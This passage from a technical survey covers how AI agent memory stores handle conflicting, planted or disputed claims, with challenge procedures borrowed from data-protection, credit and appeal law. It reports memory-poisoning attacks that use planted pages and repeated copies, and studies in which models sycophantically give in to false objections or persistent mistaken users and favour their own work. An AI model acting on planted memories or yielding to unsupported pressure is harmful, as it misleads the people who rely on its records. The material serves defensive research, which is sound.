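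In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a source's authority to limit what its claims can establish. They rank claims from least to most binding on the agent: descriptions, attributes, preferences, rules and permissions. They then set the highest rank each source can establish. The user's own words can establish any kind of claim, but only for that user. Another person in the conversation can establish at most their own attributes. A web page, an email or a tool's output can establish only a description of its contents. The agent may use a claim only at its own rank or its source's limit, whichever is lower. If a downloaded page includes the claim that anyone may publish L at any time, the agent can report that claim but can't treat it as permission to publish.

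In tests with planted content, SAFE-Mem cut the share of successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Adding copies barely helped an attacker, because copies never raise a source's ceiling. Another defence, which looks for agreement among memories, let through 36.0% of attacks with three paraphrased copies and 68.1% with five, while SAFE-Mem let through between 5.6% and 7.5%.

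Under these ceilings, SAFE-Mem would let the release agent report the status that the key server's page shows for K but not rely on it when publishing, because the page is a tool output. To allow that, a builder would have to raise the server's ceiling for that one subject. Authority also doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a user's mistaken statement has as much authority as a correct one. The agent can use authority to decide which claims may count towards a decision, then weigh those by age and reliability. When two claims tied for the highest authority contradict each other, SAFE-Mem marks both as contested and the agent reports the disagreement.

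### How models handle conflicting notes

Many agents put both claims in the prompt and let the language model weigh them. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how well this works with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In half of the 300 scenarios, the model had to choose an action and the only relevant information was an outdated note. The models followed the note 92% to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompt suggested that it was out of date.

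In the other half, the prompt also contained the correct value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar listing the right meeting room. The larger models then ignored a plain outdated note, but not one made to look current. The table shows how often the models followed the outdated note, and how accurate they were with three ways of presenting the conflict.

| Result | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
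|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows a plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the most misleading version | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Accuracy with both items unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Accuracy with sources and dates added | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the outdated item removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A false date misled the larger models most. Dating the note later than the correct item raised reliance on it by 52 and 56 percentage points in the two larger models, compared with 26 and 15 points in the two smaller ones. A difference of one day was enough. The larger models read the dates correctly, so they seem to have applied last-write-wins, trusting the most recent entry, to a date that was wrong. Giving the note an official-sounding source had less effect, adding 11 to 14 points at every size.

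A model that prefers a later note to an earlier calendar entry may not be making a mistake, since the test simply defines the calendar as correct. The scenarios come from templates, and the largest model tested is far smaller than those behind most current agents. Still, a date in the store evidently has a strong effect on the model reading it, so it should be the date of the observation, not of the import. Extra reasoning didn't help in the two model sizes where it was tested. The 8B model still followed every outdated note that had no competing entry, and the 0.6B model followed slightly more of them than it did without the extra reasoning.

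### Fixed scores and lists of candidates

CRT weighs claims without a language model, by averaging three scores between 0 and 1 for recency, type of evidence and the source's track record. A verified message from a user scores 1.00 as evidence, a database record 0.90, a tool's output 0.85 and an agent's bare assertion 0.30. CRT ignores an agent's stated confidence. If two claims' averages are within 0.05 of each other, CRT keeps both.

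For the publishing day, suppose both reports are verified messages, and the January claim (Friday) scores 0.7 for recency to reflect the 30% chance of a switch. Friday then gets (0.7 + 1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.87 and Tuesday gets (1 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.90. The gap is about 0.03, so CRT keeps both, in line with the advice to ask. But the default setting halves recency every 24 hours, so the January claim scores almost nothing for recency and Tuesday wins by 0.90 to 0.63. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it needs a sensible rate of change for each kind of fact.

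Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with last-write-wins on questions answered from web pages and on a synthetic test of shared memory. They measured how often each method chose a wrong value when the right one was available, as a share of the cases it decided. On the web questions, this rate was 12.2% for last-write-wins and 3.9% for CRT. On the synthetic test, it was 23.3% and 12.7%. CRT made fewer errors because it decided much less often, in 21% of the web cases compared with 89% for last-write-wins. If undecided cases count as errors, CRT got 40% of all cases right on the synthetic test, compared with 57% for last-write-wins. Deciding less often is therefore worthwhile only if leaving a question open does less harm than a wrong answer. Jlassi and colleagues suggest choosing the 0.05 threshold by comparing those two harms, which is the fifth step of the method above.

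When CRT can't resolve a conflict, it leaves the old claim active and stores the new one as pending. An agent that reads only the active claim would still publish on Friday and wouldn't see that anyone had said Tuesday.

The BeliefMem store in *Belief Memory* returns up to four competing candidates, each with a score. A language model rates how strongly a new observation supports a candidate. If the candidate has score p and the support is d, the new score is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), capped at 0.99. Evidence for a rival cuts a candidate's score to 0.25.

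Suppose Friday has a score of 0.9 and the June message supports Tuesday with a strength of 0.7. Tuesday enters at 0.7 and Friday drops to 0.25. A copy of the June message raises Tuesday to 0.91, because the formula treats every report as independent. If someone then mentions Friday again with a strength of 0.7, Friday rises to 0.78 and Tuesday drops to 0.25. The newest report has a large advantage, no matter who made it. *Belief Memory* describes the scores as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so the agent shouldn't use them directly to calculate expected loss.

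Even these rough scores helped the models that read them. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next-best memory system. When the store kept the candidates but the search no longer returned their scores, the success rate fell to 51.8%.

### Showing the whole conflict

In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested whether a store should choose between conflicting claims. Three agents debated each question for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer. The store held facts from long conversations, along with a planted falsehood that contradicted the right answer to each question. One version of the store passed on only its highest-ranked claim, while the other passed on all the competing claims with their writers, trust scores and amount of support.

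Showing the whole conflict raised the F1 score from 0.116 to 0.456. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of planted falsehoods that succeeded fell from 22 to 7 out of 122, and the agents used about the same number of tokens.

The researchers also tested a filter meant to keep untrustworthy claims out of the store, but it lowered F1 by 0.075. The filter favoured claims about people and things already in the store, which described all of the planted falsehoods but only 53% of the correct answers. It rejected 3 falsehoods and marked existing claims as replaced 123 times, sometimes when they were true.

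The experiment was limited to one language model, gpt-oss-120b, to conflicts created from a template, and to questions that a single stored fact could answer, about a fifth of the total. The researchers had planned to retrieve at most 40 facts per question, but raised the limit to 200 when they found that the search was missing about three quarters of the planted contradictions. With the original limit, the gain on the affected questions was 0.084, and the drop in successful falsehoods, from 5 to 3 of 51, could easily be chance. Giving the agents the entire conversation still produced more accurate answers than any search, though it used about 13 times as many tokens.

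The comparison also put the store that picked a winner at a disadvantage, because its ranking preferred recent claims and the researchers dated every falsehood 30 days later than the truth. Most of the falsehoods still failed, but the F1 score stayed very low, so the agents must often have given neither the true answer nor the false one. Showing the conflict probably helped largely because it put the correct value back in the prompt. The result is strong evidence against settling conflicts by date when an attacker can choose the date, but weaker evidence against settling them at all.

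### When a store should settle on one answer

When LatticeMind writes a claim that conflicts with a stored one, it compares the evidence for the two, makes one current and keeps the other as contested or superseded. On 75 questions with conflicting evidence, with the sources labelled only A, B and C, it answered 97% correctly. A single model that read all the evidence scored 63%, and a majority vote of several agents scored 61%. A version for software projects scored 0.51 on two real code histories, lower than the 0.61 scored by an ordinary language model summary. Its fixed categories probably missed some of the evidence in those histories.

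When the store settles a conflict itself, the model doesn't have to repeat the comparison, and small models may need that help. Hu and Ramachandran found that removing the outdated item was the only method that brought all four models to at least 95% accuracy. But they always removed the right item, which a real store can't guarantee. If we assume that the model answers wrongly whenever the store removes the wrong item, removal beats showing both items with their sources and dates only if the store picks correctly more than 83% of the time for the 0.6B model, 72% for the 1.7B model, 90% for the 4B model and 95% for the 8B model. Among the three larger models, the store has less room for error as the model becomes more capable.

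The release agent can keep both claims in its store but put a single answer in its prompt when the expected harm from acting on that answer is less than the trouble of asking. A short note that another source disagreed takes little space and gives the model a reason to check if something looks odd. For the publishing day, the agent should show both reports and ask the team. Until someone replies, it should leave the day blank in any field that the publishing program reads, because the program would treat a 55% guess as a fact.

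## Contest and appeal: who may challenge a stored claim and what follows

Besides the faults the release agent finds in its own store, people can bring it objections. Suppose a developer says that F, the claim that the team publishes on Fridays, is wrong. The agent has to decide whether this developer may object, whether to rely on F while it checks, and when to treat the matter as closed. Courts and data-protection laws have detailed rules for such decisions. Most agent memories store an objection as one more message, and the language model that reads it often agrees with people who are wrong.

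### The parts of a challenge in law

| | Personal data in the EU | Credit files in the US | Judgments of US federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge | The person the data describe | The person the file describes | Usually a party to the case |
| Grounds | The data are inaccurate or incomplete | The item is inaccurate or incomplete | An error of law, a clearly wrong finding of fact, or one of six grounds for reopening |
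| Burden of proof | Mainly on the organisation that holds the data | On the credit bureau, which must verify the item | On the challenger |
| Use in the meantime | Storage and little else | The bureau may go on reporting the item | The judgment stands unless a court suspends it |
| Who decides | The organisation, then a regulator or court | The bureau, then a court | A higher court on appeal, the original court on a motion to reopen |
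| Remedy | Correction, with notice to recipients | Correction or deletion | Reversal, change or a new hearing |
| When it closes | No fixed point, but the organisation can refuse excessive requests | Normally after 30 days | When the time for appeal runs out, apart from the grounds for reopening |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers facts about identifiable people, entitles a person to have wrong data about them corrected and incomplete data completed (Article 16). Under Article 18, someone who contests the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* explains that the organisation can still store the data but needs the person's permission for most other actions, including deletion. Keeping the record makes sense because nobody can judge a challenge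 properly once the disputed entry is gone. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, says the restriction is usually temporary. When data is corrected, Article 19 requires the organisation to tell everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An agent could do the same only if it kept a log of who had copied each claim.

US credit law requires more of whoever keeps the record. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a credit bureau that receives a dispute to investigate it free of charge, normally within 30 days. The bureau must correct or delete any item that it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify, so the borrower doesn't have to prove that a debt isn't theirs. It can restore a deleted item only if the lender certifies that the item is complete and accurate. It can dismiss a frivolous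 dispute, but must give reasons and identify the information it would need. It must also send the results in writing within five business days of finishing and offer to describe how it checked (U.S. Code, 2017).

Deleting disputed items that nobody can verify suits credit files, because a false debt hurts the borrower far more than a missing one hurts the bureau. Some credit-repair firms exploit this rule by sending disputes in bulk, hoping the bureau will fail to verify accurate items in time. The release agent should instead keep a disputed claim that nobody can verify and mark it as unverified. Its procedure for recovering a lost key came from an engineer who has left, so under the credit rule anyone could get the procedure deleted just by disputing it.

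A challenger also needs to see the record. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes a customer who contests a loan refusal. The company quotes archived conversations, but the customer has no comparable record.

### Standards of review and final judgments

On appeal, it becomes the challenger's job to show that the decision was wrong, and how hard that is depends on the kind of question. US appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly erroneous. They defer on facts because the trial judge heard the witnesses, while they have only a transcript. They have no similar reason to defer on the meaning of a statute, which both courts can read.

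An agent's reviewer can apply that reasoning. S, the claim that library L is signed with K, rests on a signature check that the reviewer can rerun, so the reviewer need not defer to the first result. If an earlier decision rested on a phone call with the departed engineer, the reviewer has less evidence than the person who made the call and should be slower to overturn the decision.

Once the time for appeal has passed, Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court reopen a judgment on six grounds:

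1. mistake or excusable neglect;
2. new evidence that the party could not have found in time;
3. fraud or misconduct by the other side;
4. a void judgment;
5. a judgment that someone has already satisfied, that rests on an earlier judgment since reversed, or that it is no longer fair to enforce;
6. any other reason that justifies relief, which courts reserve for extraordinary cases.

A party must apply for relief from a judgment within a reasonable time, and within a year if the ground is mistake, new evidence or fraud. Under the parallel rule of the U.S. Court of International Trade, such a motion does not suspend the judgment. But under Rule 60(a), a court can correct a clerical mistake whenever it finds one, without anyone asking (OpenJurist, *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*).

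The fifth ground lets a party reopen a judgment when another judgment it was based on no longer stands. But the dependent judgment doesn't lapse automatically, and the overruling of a precedent is normally not enough to reopen it. An agent can reopen its own conclusions more readily, because a program can recheck V, the claim that L may be published, whenever K, S or A fails.

### What a contested claim may still do

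Data-protection law restricts the use of a claim as soon as someone contests it, while a judgment stays in force during a motion to reopen. One reason for the difference is that a court has already heard both sides. The release agent can choose between these approaches by comparing expected harms. Let q be the chance that the challenge is right, H the harm of acting on a wrong claim, and D the harm of delay if the claim is right. Suspending the claim is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)D. For a release signed with K, with q = 0.1, H = 100 and D = 2, qH is 10 and (1 − q)D is 1.8, so the agent should wait. If the agent only wants to mention K in a weekly summary, H might be 1, and it can go ahead with a note that someone has questioned the key.

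Suspending a contested claim can make an agent less cautious. Suppose somebody contests a stored claim that a work's licence forbids redistribution. If the agent stopped relying on the claim, it would be free to publish the work. While a claim is contested, the agent should therefore stop using it to justify actions but still follow any prohibition based on it. Otherwise, anyone could get around a prohibition by disputing the claim behind it.

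### Contest and rollback in Memory of Memory

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built a store with explicit operations for several of these outcomes. It keeps one current value for each attribute, such as the publishing day, along with all the values that this one displaced. For each new statement, a language model chooses an operation, and a program applies it:

| Operation | Day before | What someone writes | Day after | The other value |
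|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Friday | "From next week we publish on Thursdays" | Thursday | Friday, kept as superseded |
| Contest | Friday | "I heard it was Thursday" | Friday, flagged as contested | Thursday, kept as an alternative |
| Reject | Friday | "It was never Friday. It's Thursday" | Thursday | Friday, kept as contradicted |
| Revoke | Thursday, which replaced Friday | "Ignore the message about Thursdays" | Friday | Thursday, kept as revoked |
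| Resolve | Friday, contested by Thursday | "I checked with the lead, and it's Thursday" | Thursday | Friday, kept as contradicted |

A sixth operation only records extra support for the current value. Accept and reject both replace Friday with Thursday, but reject marks Friday as wrong (a revision), while accept marks it only as outdated (an update).

Revoke works by rollback. Each value links to the one it replaced, so the program follows the link from Thursday back to Friday and makes Friday current again. If the day had gone from Friday to Thursday to Tuesday, two retractions would bring back Friday. The person who withdraws the message doesn't have to remember the earlier value.

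Rollback is right when the replacement was a mistake, but it can be dangerous when the replacement recorded a real change. Suppose the security staff revoke key 1 and issue key 2, and someone then steals key 2. If the agent records the theft as a revoke of key 2, the program makes key 1 current again, even though the staff had already revoked it. When the revoked value recorded a real change, the entry should be left empty, but the store allows this only when there is no earlier value to return to.

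Qin and Lu tested rollback on 140 simulated cases. In each, an object had a known location, a false report placed it elsewhere, and a later message withdrew the report without repeating the original location. Their store recovered the original location in 100% of cases. With retention switched off, new values overwrote old ones, so it could recover none. A store of raw text recovered 97.9% when the withdrawal came straight after the false report, and 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came between them. Graphiti, the graph-based store with dates, still held the old location in every case but recovered none, because it has no operation for making an old value current again.

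In another 140 cases, two reports gave different locations with no reason to prefer either, and a later check established the correct one. Memory of Memory flagged every conflict before the check and answered 97.9% of questions correctly after it. The raw store detected 96.4% of the conflicts but answered only 57.1% of questions correctly after the check, because the model had to weigh the old reports again for every question.

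These tests used short template sentences and a small model with 4 billion parameters. In the more natural conversations that Qin and Lu tried, nearly every operation was an accept, so those conversations give little evidence of how well a model recognises a challenge. The store also treats all speakers alike, so a stranger's message can replace the team lead's. Contesting a claim requires a rival value, so a developer who says only that F has no basis, without offering an alternative to Friday, cannot contest it.

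### Requests to see, edit and erase memories

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested whether an agent carries out users' ordinary requests to show, change or forget what it has stored. They asked the agent what its memory held on a topic and graded the answer for completeness, sources, current status and invented details. They also gave it a chain of related facts, then asked it to change one and forget another. A request to change or forget a fact counted as successful only if the agent had first shown that it knew the fact.

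| Memory system | Reporting what is stored | Erase requests that worked | Edit requests that worked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole recent history in the prompt | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 82.6% | 47.0% | 3.1% |

Some of the zeros reflect the test setup. Mem0 can delete a record by its identifier, but the software that connected it to the benchmark didn't offer this function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes only text that matches exactly. Letta and MilaMem can act on a request in plain language, so their results are better evidence, and they still failed more than half the time. MilaMem, which Goel and colleagues built themselves, hides the entry from search but keeps it in a raw log, which may be enough for a retraction but not for a deletion.

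To pass the edit test, the agent had to give only the new answer to questions about facts that depended on the changed one. An answer that mentioned both the old and new versions failed, although a user might find it helpful. The low scores therefore combine edits that were never made, edits that didn't reach dependent facts, and answers that included too much history.

Goel and colleagues recommend letting people view and correct entries directly instead of asking the agent to do it. This would also let a challenger point to the exact entry in dispute. An erased claim can still come back when the agent rereads an old conversation, much as a deleted debt can return to a credit file. The closest thing HEAMS tested was a filter that enforced rules such as "do not retain the user's health information". With it, MilaMem recalled at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost about the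 same share of the permitted ones.

### Models that yield to unsupported objections

Many agents let the language model that receives an objection decide whether to accept it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of models' answers and false counter-claims changed 15% to 34%.

Changing an answer can also correct it, so the effect of an objection on accuracy depends on how many right answers the model abandons and how many wrong ones it corrects. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of those right answers the model then abandoned, and c the share of wrong answers it corrected. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)c −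 ak, so the objection raises accuracy only if a is below c/(c + k).

With room for a long reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. At those rates, accuracy rises only if it starts below 76%. The model started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. When it could write only 96 tokens, it corrected far fewer errors and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

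If 95% of the claims in a memory store were right and people challenged them at random, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 11 points. But people don't challenge claims at random. If half of the claims they challenged were wrong, accuracy on those claims would rise by about 15 points. The agent should therefore record how often past challenges turned out to be right.

Lee's models could see the right answer among four options and reason their way to it. Agents can rarely do this with stored facts, since they can't work out by reasoning which day a team publishes. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested small open models on short factual questions without options. One model still got 81 questions wrong after being asked again. Further asking corrected two of them, and a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Across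 the models tested, a retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it didn't. But a plausible wrong answer from the user also replaced many right ones. An objection to F that offers no new day is therefore a reason for the agent to look the day up, and the agent still needs to check a proposed new day at its source.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models and found that the models that gave way when a user stated an opposing opinion were mostly not the ones that gave way when a user objected without stating one. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by recalculating, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion,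 it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

Storing the reasons with a claim may help an agent keep a correct claim when it is challenged, though not reliably. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation of its correct answer, it changed that answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often with objections than without. When they gave it only the result, the increase was 17 to 32 points. They could not confirm the benefit on new problems, and a flawed derivation also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer.

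Repeated challenges are more dangerous than a single objection. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with four commercial models about 100 false assumptions. The models endorsed the false assumption within 5 turns in 25% to 51% of cases, and within 25 turns in 65% to 97%. These figures include the few cases in which a model didn't state the correct position at the start. For the three models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of the examinable cases where they gave in. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for fallacious logical arguments. An agent that reconsiders a claim in every message will therefore probably give in to a user who keeps arguing. A program outside the conversation should hold the claim's status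 and change it only when someone submits new evidence.

### False challenges and self-review

Even failed challenges can do harm. If every objection to K suspended releases for a day, one message a day would stop the team from publishing. The agent can limit this by suspending a claim only once on the same grounds and by giving more weight to challenges from people with a good record. It also needs protection from challenges hidden in documents. When Goel and colleagues planted malicious memories in MilaMem, its answers were unaffected in 40% of 360 attacks. Screening each entry with a language model before storage raised that share to 85%, but the remaining 15% is still too many for a claim that controls publishing.

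An agent is a poor judge of appeals against its own conclusions. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to score sets of story requirements. The models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had chosen them. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. An agent's builder can therefore send an appeal to a separate model call without revealing which side the agent took. This removes the bias caused by the label but not the mistakes that both calls share, so the reviewer also needs evidence that the first decision lacked, such as a new check or a person's answer.

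### A challenge to F from filing to closure

F entered the store as a fact after the team lead ignored the agent's suggestion of Fridays. On Monday, a developer objects.

1. **Filing.** She writes that F was only the agent's suggestion and that nobody agreed to it. She belongs to the team and gives a reason, so the agent opens a dispute. SAFE-Mem already limits what each source can establish, but a rule about who may open a dispute is a proposal.
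2. **Access to the record.** The agent shows her F and the conversation behind it. Existing stores can do this if they kept the conversation and a link to it.
3. **Use in the meantime.** The agent keeps F but schedules nothing on the strength of it. She has named no other day, so Memory of Memory's contest operation doesn't fit. CUPMem's "unknown" status does. Making the publishing program refuse a disputed day is a proposal.
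4. **Burden and deadline.** The agent has until Wednesday to verify F. If it can't, F stays suspended, and the agent doesn't delete it. This is a proposal modelled on credit disputes.
5. **Decision.** The conversation confirms her account, but it doesn't show the right day. The agent asks the team lead, who says that the team has always published on Thursdays. Current agents can ask such a question. Recording in advance who decides each kind of dispute is a proposal.
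6. **Remedy.** The agent applies Memory of Memory's reject operation, which makes Thursday current and keeps F as contradicted. A program like Tether's can follow links to a release that the agent had planned for Friday. Telling other agents that copied F is a proposal based on Article 19.
7. **Appeal.** A second developer produces a calendar that says Friday. A release manager who took no part in the decision finds that it belongs to another team, and upholds the decision. Sending appeals to someone independent is a proposal.
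8. **Closure.** The agent stores the decision, the reasons and the grounds for reopening it, such as new evidence or a forged message. A month later, the second developer sends the same calendar again. The agent replies with the earlier decision and keeps publishing on Thursdays. This rule is also a proposal.

If the team lead later moves publishing to Tuesdays, nobody has to reopen the dispute. The agent uses the accept operation, which existing systems support, and keeps a record that Thursday was correct until then.
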